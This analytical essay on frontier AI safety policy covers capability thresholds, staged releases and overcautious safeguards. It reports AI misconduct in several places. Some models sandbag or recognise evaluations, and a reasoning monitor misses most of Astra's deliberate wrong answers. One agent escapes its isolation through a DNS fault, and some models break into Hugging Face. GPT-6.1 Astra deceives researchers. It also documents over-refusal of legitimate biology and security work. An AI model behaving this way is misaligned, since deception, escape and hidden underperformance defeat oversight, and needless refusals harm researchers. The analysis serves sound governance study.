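If ability doubles every 4 months and the developer needs 6 months to prepare, the developer should act once its model reaches about 35% of the dangerous level. If that level is a hacking task that would take an expert 40 hours, this means acting once the model can manage tasks that would take an expert about 14 hours.

| Ability doubles every | 1 month needed | 3 months needed | 6 months needed | 12 months needed |
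|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 35% | 13% | 2% |
| 4 months | 84% | 59% | 35% | 13% |
| 8 months | 92% | 77% | 59% | 35% |

The formula only works on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as the length of task a model can complete. It doesn't work for exam marks, since a model that scores 60% can't double its score.

It also assumes steady growth, but capabilities often jump from one model to the next. OpenAI tested models on attacking software like that used in its own systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against 1 of 22 targets while Astra succeeded against 10. If the developer tests only finished models, the margin has to cover a jump like this. It should also cover improvements other people make after the tests. If better tools could raise a model's performance by half, the developer should divide the fraction by 1.5, which lowers it from 35% to 24%.

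Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold buffer. If that applied to ability, the company would have acted when a model reached a sixth of the dangerous level. This would leave about 10 months to prepare if ability doubled every 4 months, or about 5 months if it doubled every 2. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. The company switched to informal estimates of how much a model's results would improve with further training and research.

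Anthropic was right that nobody could justify a margin of exactly six, but outsiders can check a number more easily than an informal estimate made by a company that wants to release its model. A developer could instead publish the doubling time and preparation time it assumes and correct them as evidence comes in. The margin would still be a guess, but readers could see which assumption had changed.

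A margin also means that every model between the action level and the dangerous level gets safeguards that its ability doesn't yet justify, so a six-month margin produces about six months of deliberate false alarms. Developers can shrink the margin by preparing earlier. METR's post on the biology trial separates the date when a developer should start building safeguards from the date when they must work reliably. If the safeguards are already built and only a month of testing remains, a developer whose models double in ability every 4 months can wait until its models reach 84% of the dangerous level. If it has to wait for a trial like the 2025 one, which took almost eight months from the first session to publication, it should act at about 25%.

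### When a model recognises a test

These calculations assume that a model performs as well as it can when tested. Apollo Research, which checks AI systems for deception, spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra, and OpenAI published the results. At a high reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 41.1% of samples that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but concluded that this result was not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

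Apollo tested Astra's behavior rather than its capabilities, but a model that can tell when it is being tested could also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a programming test, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures.

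These results show that OpenAI might not notice if Astra deliberately underperformed, and the company itself says it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra underperformed here because OpenAI had instructed it to, so the results do not show that it would do so unprompted.

Even a small chance of sandbagging makes a clean result much weaker evidence of safety. The test in the earlier hypothetical example catches 90% of dangerous models and passes 70% of safe ones, so a clean result divides the odds of danger by seven. If one in ten dangerous models would hide its ability, the test catches only 81% of them, and a clean result divides the odds by less than four.

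A more accurate test doesn't solve this problem. If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would successfully hide its ability, a clean result can divide the odds that the model is dangerous by ten at most, even if the test is otherwise perfect. For the $5 trillion loss considered earlier, the developer had to divide them by about 11,000. To do that with a clean result, it would need to be confident that the chance of successful hiding was below 1 in 11,000, and nobody has the evidence to support that.

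Strong results do not have this weakness, because a model can't fake a successful break-in to a browser. Testers should therefore worry about contamination when a model does well and about sandbagging when it does badly. They can reduce the risk of sandbagging by training a copy of the model to do its best on similar tasks, or by investigating when a new model scores worse than an older one for no obvious reason. They can also make tests more realistic, though that is getting harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. The institute could not tell how much this affected the model's behaviour.

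### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this weak, the decision often depends on whether the developer requires proof that a model is dangerous before adding strict safeguards, or proof that it is not dangerous before leaving them off.

In the earlier invented example, a flagged model has a 25% chance of being dangerous and a model with a clean result has a 1.6% chance. Suppose one developer adds strict safeguards only if danger is more likely than not. It will never add them, so out of 1,000 models it will miss all 100 dangerous ones. Another developer adds them unless the chance of danger is below 1%. It will always add them, including to the 900 safe models. The test cannot change either developer's decision. If the test caught 99% of dangerous models and flagged only 1% of safe ones, the two developers would make the same decision about every model. The burden of proof matters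 so much in biology because the tests there are far less accurate than that.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it. Anthropic expected that it might have to do this for "a substantial period" with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold. OpenAI applied the same principle to Astra in August 2026.

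Under its current policy, Anthropic will consider the automated-research threshold met "if we determine" that its models can replace its researchers or have dramatically sped up AI progress. A plausible crossing is therefore not enough to trigger the safeguards, though it probably would have been under the 2025 rule. This difference helps explain the dispute over the July models, which METR thought might have crossed the threshold.

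Requiring developers to show that a model is safe gives them a better incentive to test it well, because they can't clear even a harmless model without good tests. If a company only has to restrict its model once it has proved the model dangerous, it gains from weak tests and half-hearted elicitation, because both make the model look harmless.

The drawback is that nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability. Once the quick tests are too easy, they can't rule out the ability in any new model, so the threshold no longer distinguishes one model from another and the safeguards become permanent. That may be acceptable for a classifier that blocks a narrow set of biology questions, but it is much harder to accept for a halt in development, so a developer should want stronger evidence of danger before halting.

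A company can put safeguards on its own model because it suspects danger, but it usually needs positive evidence to persuade anyone else to do the same. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade competitors and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made its case weak. The need for evidence gives a company a reason to keep running slow trials even after its own safeguards are in place.

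## Releasing a model in stages and deciding when to widen access

Even after careful testing, a developer doesn't know how its model will behave with millions of users, some of whom are attackers. The developer can find out gradually by letting a few people use the model first. Software companies have released ordinary programs this way for years. This approach works well for common, mild failures but much less well for rare catastrophes.

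### How software companies release new versions

Engineers often start with a shadow deployment, in which the new version receives the same real requests as the old one, but users see only the old version's answers. This protects users from the new version's mistakes, though engineers can't learn how users would react to its answers. Shadow deployment is harder with an AI agent that takes actions, because two copies can't both send the same email, so engineers have to simulate the consequences. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran it in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

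The engineers then give the new version to a small share of users, called the canary. Everyone else stays on the old version and serves as the control. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives, but it receives only 5% of traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. The engineers compare the two groups over the same period, because a comparison of the service before and after the change could pick up the effects of something else that happened in between. If the canary does much worse, they return its users to the old version. Google advises doing this before looking for the cause.

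Google warns that engineers can define acceptable behaviour too strictly or too loosely, and that a noisy measure may lead staff to ignore the canary process or switch it off.

A canary release reveals common errors quickly. If the old version fails 1 request in 1,000 and the new one fails 2 in 1,000, engineers need about 23,500 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A busy website receives that many in minutes. To distinguish 1 failure in a million from 2 in a million, they need about 23.5 million requests in each group.

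Google decides when to stop releasing new versions of a service by using an error budget, the amount of failure it will accept over a period, usually a month. A service with a 99.9% availability target has a budget of 0.1%, or about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Under Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, developers can launch new features freely while some of the budget is left. Once they have used it up, they can make only urgent security fixes and repairs until the service is back within its budget or a new month begins.

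The faulty version in the canary example would use up a 43-minute budget in 3.6 hours if everyone received it, but would take three days with 5% of traffic. Gradual releases therefore let developers try more new features for the same amount of failure, an argument that O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* also makes.

Error budgets are useful partly because the people who want to launch and the people who want to wait agree on the limit before either side knows which release it will block. An AI developer could set one for needless refusals, or for small unwanted actions by an agent. Since even one catastrophe would be too many, it could count near misses instead. For example, it might allow four confirmed ways around its biology classifier in a month and stop widening access when somebody finds a fifth. This budget should refill only after the developer has fixed the causes, not simply because the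 month has ended, as Google's can.

### What a trial without incidents can show

The 3/*n* rule for testing safeguards also applies to a trial release. If each use of a model has a chance *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 uses without serious harm.

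| Harm rate to rule out | Clean uses needed | Harmful uses still possible in the next billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Up to 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Up to 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | Up to 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | Up to 1 |

If one harmful use occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs about 47,000 uses with no second incident to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000.

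The same arithmetic limits how fast a developer can safely widen access. A stage with no incidents is compatible with an average of up to three incidents in a next stage of the same size, or up to 30 in one ten times larger. A company can accept 30 rude answers but not 30 successful attacks on hospitals. To rule out even one such attack in the next stage, the current stage would have to be larger than the next.

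These figures are also too optimistic, because they assume that early uses resemble later ones. Suppose 100 testers each use the model 300 times, for a total of 30,000 uses. If the danger depends mainly on who is using the model, the effective sample is 100 people, and the developer can rule out only that more than about 3% of such people would cause harm. The developer also chose these testers because it trusted them, so it has learned almost nothing about attackers. If 1 person in 100,000 would attempt an attack, a release to 100 million people reaches about 1,000 attackers. A group of 100 testers would probably include none, even if the developer picked them at random.

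Attacks may also take time to begin, because attackers first have to learn a model's weaknesses. A quiet first month of general release is therefore weak evidence that the sixth will be quiet too. Developers can hire experts to attack the model before real attackers do, since a few determined attempts can reveal more than thousands of harmless answers, as in Kaur's example.

Some harm takes even longer to discover. Suppose victims take six months on average to discover a break-in, with the same chance of discovery each day. In a one-month trial with uses spread evenly through it, they would discover only about 8% of the break-ins before the trial ended. The 30,000 clean uses would then provide only as much evidence as about 2,400, enough to rule out a rate above roughly 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 10,000.

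A developer can fix this last problem by waiting longer or looking harder for victims, but more use without incident by trusted people won't fix the others. The developer should treat a trial without incidents as evidence that common failures are under control, and look for evidence about rare ones in expert attacks and tests of its safeguards.

### A plan with six stages

The plan below adapts these methods to AI models. The conditions become harder to meet as the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what.

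| Stage | Evidence needed to begin | When to stop | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Other strong models have tried and failed to break the isolation around the training environment | The model reaches the internet, or staff can't quickly explain a serious alert | Yes, unless the model has affected outside systems |
| Internal use | The model respects restrictions in tests, and monitors notice when it doesn't | It works around a restriction or sends data out of the company | Mostly, but staff must check the work it did |
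| Vetted testers | The developer has assessed it against the threshold, and experts have attacked its safeguards | A tester misuses it, or an outsider gets into a tester's account | The developer can end access, but can't take back what testers learned |
| Restricted professional access | The developer has fixed the problems testers found, and can identify and ban each user | Misuse or near misses go over the budget | As above, with more people |
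| General access | Safeguards hold against attackers who try repeatedly and share what works | Someone finds a widely usable way around them that the developer can't fix quickly | It can withdraw the model, at a high cost to customers |
| Published weights | The model stays below the threshold after hostile retraining and with better tools | The developer can no longer stop it | No |

The third column needs to be specific before the stage begins. An entry such as "Stop if there are serious problems" leaves the decision about what counts as serious to people who have by then promised customers a launch date.

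OpenAI described its own version of staged release in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The three stages are research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model to behave. Once the model is in use, the company relies more on classifiers and on alignment (the model doing what its developers intend).

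During research the model has no live internet connection. OpenAI surrounds it with several barriers, has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and monitors everything a frontier research model does. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for being strictest at this stage. The model hasn't finished its safety training, it carries out huge numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one, and researchers sometimes run it on a larger scale than any customer would. For example, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents together on a famous mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes equations.

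The barriers have failed once since OpenAI strengthened them. On September 20, an agent training on search tasks found a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff didn't stop the work until two and a half hours had passed. Under the rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top priority, they far exceeded that limit.

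OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers. It now pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet. A new system, Control Room, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Automatic pausing matters more than Control Room in this case, because the delay in September came before anyone stopped the work, and stopping a model faster doesn't help while people are still deciding whether to stop it.

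OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes making the first stage more formal by requiring developers to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. (Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding successful attempts.) The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now appear earlier, during development. A staged release plan therefore needs to start before public release.

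In the second stage, employees use the model outside its isolated environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. This is a big step because a model that misbehaves here can damage the systems its developer needs to control it. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and replays past Codex sessions to see how it would have acted. It also installs the same cyber and biology classifiers that it uses for the public.

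OpenAI has also had to step back at this stage. It paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model took actions it shouldn't have, then built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. Before restoring access, the company replayed some of the situations in which the model had gone wrong, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. Replaying past failures is a good test for resuming after a rollback because it checks whether the repair addresses the problems that made it necessary, but the model may still fail in ways the test doesn't cover.

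Before releasing a model to outsiders, OpenAI runs more safety tests, brings in third parties for its most capable models and reviews the alerts from internal use. After release, it investigates suspicious users across several accounts, which can reveal an attack that looks harmless in any one conversation. It also treats restricted access for vetted specialists as a safeguard, with its Daybreak programme for cybersecurity and its Rosalind model for the life sciences.

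OpenAI still conducts these reviews itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders could judge the reviews much better if OpenAI published in advance what result a model needs to pass each one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) goes further, proposing that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the criteria for who can use which models. Simple models for education would stay open to everyone, identification and record-keeping requirements would increase with capability, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models. This scheme would rule out the general release of a model like Astra, so it would restrict ordinary users much more than OpenAI's does.

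### Why published weights come last

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users, limit how fast they use the model, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain explain that the company loses these powers over any downloaded copy of the weights. Whoever has the copy can remove the safeguards, combine the model with others, connect it to new tools and pass it on. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

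The developer's tests cover only the version it published. A later version might fail them, and nobody has to test it before using it. When it publishes a model, the developer should assume that people will remove every safeguard, and ask whether the model without them is far enough below the threshold to leave a margin for future improvements.

Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can study them, hospitals can keep private data on their own machines, and people can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Toh and Jain accept these benefits and object only to publishing the most capable models. A developer can often provide some of these benefits reversibly first, for example by giving outside researchers deeper access to a model it hosts. A developer that withholds the weights may lose those benefits, but it can still publish them later.

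### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried a staged release long before it had capability thresholds. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and held back the full version because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI first published a version with 124 million, then one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

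The gaps between releases gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. One group, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the version before it scored 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish the full model. It had also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

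So the evidence did affect the final decision, but all of it supported going ahead. It is hard to know what would have changed OpenAI's mind. The company couldn't count how often people used the published versions or for what, so although it found no misuse, it had no usable *n* for the 3/*n* rule. It also couldn't reverse a release. If it had discovered serious misuse in June, it could have withheld the larger versions, but it couldn't have recalled the two already out.

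Outside replication also limited the value of waiting. In August 2019 two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of the full-size GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. The fears at the time look excessive for such a weak model, but the researchers who studied it couldn't have known that from the small version released first.

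### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic instead gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

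The aim was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* later made the same argument, calling the present a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can gain an advantage. A restricted stage of this kind produces evidence about the model and also makes the next stage safer, because later users can't exploit flaws that have been repaired. Mozilla, for instance, reported fixing 271 flaws that the model had found in its Firefox browser.

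The benefit of a restricted stage depends on how long repairs take. If defenders need three months to write a patch and get most users to install it, ending the stage after one month lets general users look for the same flaws while many computers are still vulnerable. Extending the stage long after the repairs are finished gains little, and competitors may release equally strong models in the meantime.

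Restricting access also took more than choosing trustworthy partners. Bloomberg reported in the same month that a small group of unauthorised people had been using the model through an outside contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Fifty approved organisations can have thousands of employees and suppliers between them, and any of these people could expose a password that lets an outsider in.

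Later in April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was weaker at hacking than Mythos, to general users with new safeguards against cyber misuse. It planned to use what it learned about those safeguards to prepare for a wider release of models like Mythos. This was a sensible way around the problem of trusted testers, because the safeguards faced real attackers while the model behind them was less dangerous. The evidence applies only partly to stronger models, because they attract more capable attackers, who have more to gain from getting past the safeguards.

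Anthropic has since released further Mythos models, up to Mythos 5.2 in November. But by the end of that month it had paused general releases, which means that after seven months its staged approach had not produced safeguards it considered good enough for the next step.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra's general release came less than four weeks after the company began to suspect that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI changed several decisions because of what it learned during that time and shortly afterwards.

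| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It couldn't rule out Critical ability | Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| By August 18 | Many research systems didn't meet its new security requirements | Paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold |
| August 28 | The new requirements were in place | Restarted the large run |
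| September 1 | Tests placed Astra past the threshold, and its safeguards had improved | Announced that it would release Astra soon, with limits on cyber use |
| September 3 | OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough under its framework | Released Astra to general users |
| September 28 | The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not met its safety standard | Confirmed that it would not release that version |

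The August pauses were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored, and said that the security changes caused great cost and delay to its research. In July, some of its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to build a new test, which included tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

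OpenAI also divided the release by function. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, general users can have Astra find and fix security problems in code, but it refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a program that shows how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them later to defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its restricted-access programme.

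This lets most people benefit from the model while a few test its most dangerous abilities. But both groups use the same underlying model, so the division depends entirely on the safeguards that enforce it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers have to stop the remaining requests, roughly 1 in 12, and investigators have to find the users who persist. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from risky accounts, which helps only if OpenAI can identify them.

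OpenAI gave testers access to the advanced functions at about the same time as it released Astra to general users, so the testers could not have completed a full trial first. If they later found a way to unlock those functions from an ordinary account, general users would already have the model. The overlap is easier to defend because OpenAI hosts Astra and could still have changed the safeguards or withdrawn the model. A developer that published a model's weights could not make this defense, because it could not change or withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

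Sandbagging tests before the release had shown that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was less likely to break restrictions in the first place, and extended its monitoring to all public use of Astra with tools. That is a reasonable answer for now, but it relies on evidence that bad behaviour is rare rather than evidence that OpenAI could catch it, and short trials are bad at measuring rare behaviour.

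OpenAI held back the next version because it failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had expected to launch it in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

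The cyber threshold alone couldn't have led to that decision, because OpenAI had released the previous version even though it was already at the highest level. To decide whether to widen access, a developer also has to check how the model behaves and whether the safeguards work on that version. OpenAI found the problem while the model was still inside the company, so it could cancel the launch without taking anything away from customers.

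## How to recognise a threshold that is too strict

A threshold that is too strict rarely causes an incident that prompts an investigation. Biologists get worse answers and security teams switch to another model, but the developer may take the lack of incidents as a sign that its safeguards are working, so an auditor has to look for these effects deliberately. The table lists five signs that a threshold is too strict, with a more innocent explanation for each.

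| Sign | What an auditor can check | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Most flagged activity is legitimate | How many requests in a random sample of flagged ones experts judge harmless | Harmful requests are so rare that even a good filter mostly flags harmless ones |
| Safeguards turn away skilled defenders or scientists | Refusal rates by profession, and how many professionals leave for other models | Some of their requests look just like an attacker's |
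| Safeguards stay after evidence clears the model | Whether anyone wrote down which result would lift them | The evidence is ambiguous and doesn't clear the model |
| Required tests crowd out better ones | Hours spent on tests whose results no longer affect any decision | Old tests allow comparisons with earlier models |
| Staff argue over definitions to avoid declaring a crossing | Whether close calls always go the same way | The definition really is unclear |

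These signs suggest that something is too strict, but it may not be the threshold. Users would complain in much the same way about a threshold set too low, a poor test that put a safe model above a sensible threshold, or a clumsy safeguard on a dangerous model.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones, so about 1 flagged request in 500 is harmful. An auditor who read 100 flagged requests at random would probably find no harmful ones.

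The filter may still be worth having. If each wrong refusal wastes $10 of somebody's time, the total is $500,000, or about $5,000 for each harmful request stopped. The filter pays for itself if 1 in a million of those requests would have led to a $5 billion disaster.

If a better filter wrongly flagged only 0.05% of legitimate requests, it would stop 5,000 of them, and about 98% of flagged requests would still be harmless. Half the flags would be correct only if the filter wrongly flagged about 1 in 100,000 legitimate requests. A high share of harmless requests among those flagged is therefore weak evidence by itself that a threshold is too strict. An auditor learns more by asking how much harm the wrong refusals do and whether an available filter would make fewer of them.

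An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose professional biologists send 100,000 of the 10 million requests and receive 40,000 of the 50,000 wrong flags. The filter then wrongly refuses 40% of the biologists' requests and 0.1% of everyone else's. The developer could truthfully report an error rate of 0.5%, even though biologists would find the model almost useless.

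### What classifiers and monitoring cost

Anthropic's classifiers against biological and chemical weapons now need much less extra computing than they once did. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) starts its own design from an updated version, which still increased computing by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

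In the newer system, a lightweight detector reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier. The detector flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, but the full system refuses 0.05% of traffic. On 10 million requests, that would cut refusals from 38,000 to 5,000. The system requires about 1% more computing, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

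The new system didn't weaken protection. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none of their attacks got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. If Anthropic had raised its threshold in 2025 to spare users the refusals, it would have given up protection to avoid a problem that its engineers mostly fixed within a year.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, but this monitoring is much broader. Detectors check every small piece of text the model produces, and automated investigators, which use more computing, then examine suspicious actions, the model's reasoning and the whole course of a task. OpenAI says the share varies substantially between types of work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson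 said that the figure reflects internal research, so it doesn't mean that customers pay 20% more.

The harm from an interruption is harder to estimate because it depends on how the user is running the model. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards at launch to "create more friction than we ultimately intend". If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, losing only a few seconds. If another company's software is running the model directly, the task stops, and a false alarm could lose the user a night's work.

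Companies' own refusal figures are hard to compare. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology prompts, notes that developers claim fewer false refusals with each generation but have no shared evidence for this in scientific work. Its prompts come in sets of three that share a task and differ only in the biological target, so a difference in refusals is more likely to reflect how dangerous the model or its filter rates the target.

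### Biologists and security workers

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that safeguards obstruct biologists. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent on 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

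Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which blocked tasks before the model processed them. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. The filters seemed to react to vocabulary. One routine task names a cobra toxin because the biologist wants molecules that bind to it, as antivenom researchers do. One hazardous task involves helping to produce a toxin that the prompt never names, so the model can identify it only by inspecting an attached file.

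The comparison is a hard test for filters, because the routine tasks are full of alarming words and the hazardous ones avoid them. Wintermute and colleagues also accept that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a cautious developer might refuse some. But refusal rates for the two sets rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.91), so the stricter systems mostly refused more of both. Loosening such a filter would help both biologists and attackers, whereas a filter that accurately assessed the biology could help biologists without helping attackers. Patrick Boyle, one of the study's authors, is also a dissatisfied user. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes him on using frontier AI for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration".

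Security workers have similar complaints. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a sanctioned competition. Every request was legitimate, but for 12.2% of them the models refused or gave answers too vague to use. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for system hardening (making a computer harder to break into).

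The models refused students more often when they said they had permission, turning down 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is frustrating for honest defenders, but attackers can make the same claim, so a developer that wants to treat defenders differently has to verify who they are outside the conversation. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

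In July 2026, after AI agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company stressed that this was not an argument against safeguards, but the case does suggest that, for this kind of analysis, the safeguards slowed defenders and provided little protection, since an attacker could have switched to the same model.

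Programmes for vetted users help only the people who can get into them. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a scientist's post on OpenAI's forum, objects that this leaves out ordinary academics, particularly in countries such as Brazil. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher responding to the Nigerian government's call for a Lassa fever vaccine asks what happens when safeguards restrict work meant to prevent disease.

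Individual complaints can't show how common the problem is. An auditor could compare acceptance rates for these programmes by country and type of institution, and ask customers for their own records. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* already advises security teams to track how often models refuse them.

### Telling the three faults apart

| Fault | Evidence that points to it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
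| Threshold set too low | The model reaches the stated level, but people who use it without safeguards still can't do the harm | Move the threshold |
| Poor test | The model scores above the mark but fails when testers set it the real task | Replace the test |
| Clumsy safeguard | The model could help someone do the harm, but the filter mostly blocks people who wouldn't | Retrain the filter, or verify users and give them separate access |

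To tell whether complaints come from the safeguard or the threshold, a developer can imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful request and nothing else. If the complaints would disappear, the problem is the safeguard. If the developer would still be delaying releases and paying for heavy security around a model that couldn't do much damage, the problem is the threshold or the capability test.

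The refusals the students received look like a safeguard problem, which raising the threshold would not have fixed. OpenAI did not treat any released model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026, so its cyber threshold can't explain why GPT-4o, one of the three models in the study, refused their requests.

Claude Fable 5 is a clearer case because Anthropic tried the repair. It launched the model in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives a launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions switched across all subjects, but this average again shows little about how often biologists were affected.

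Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow specific harmless uses, took advice from experts and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology switches fell by about 85% in testing, and the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic still believed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help.

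Anthropic had made the filter broad deliberately. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It says the alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months. The wider margin was reasonable for people who don't work in biology, since they got the model sooner. It made the model less useful to biologists, a problem Anthropic could later reduce.

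Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professionals can't use it for biology research or drug development. A better filter can't fully solve this problem, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same answer, and no filter can tell them apart from the question alone. Anthropic plans to give verified researchers their own access.

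Astra had a perfect score on the public hacking benchmark, but the test was doubtful, so OpenAI replaced it. If Astra had failed the new version, the right response would have been to discard the old result and keep the threshold.

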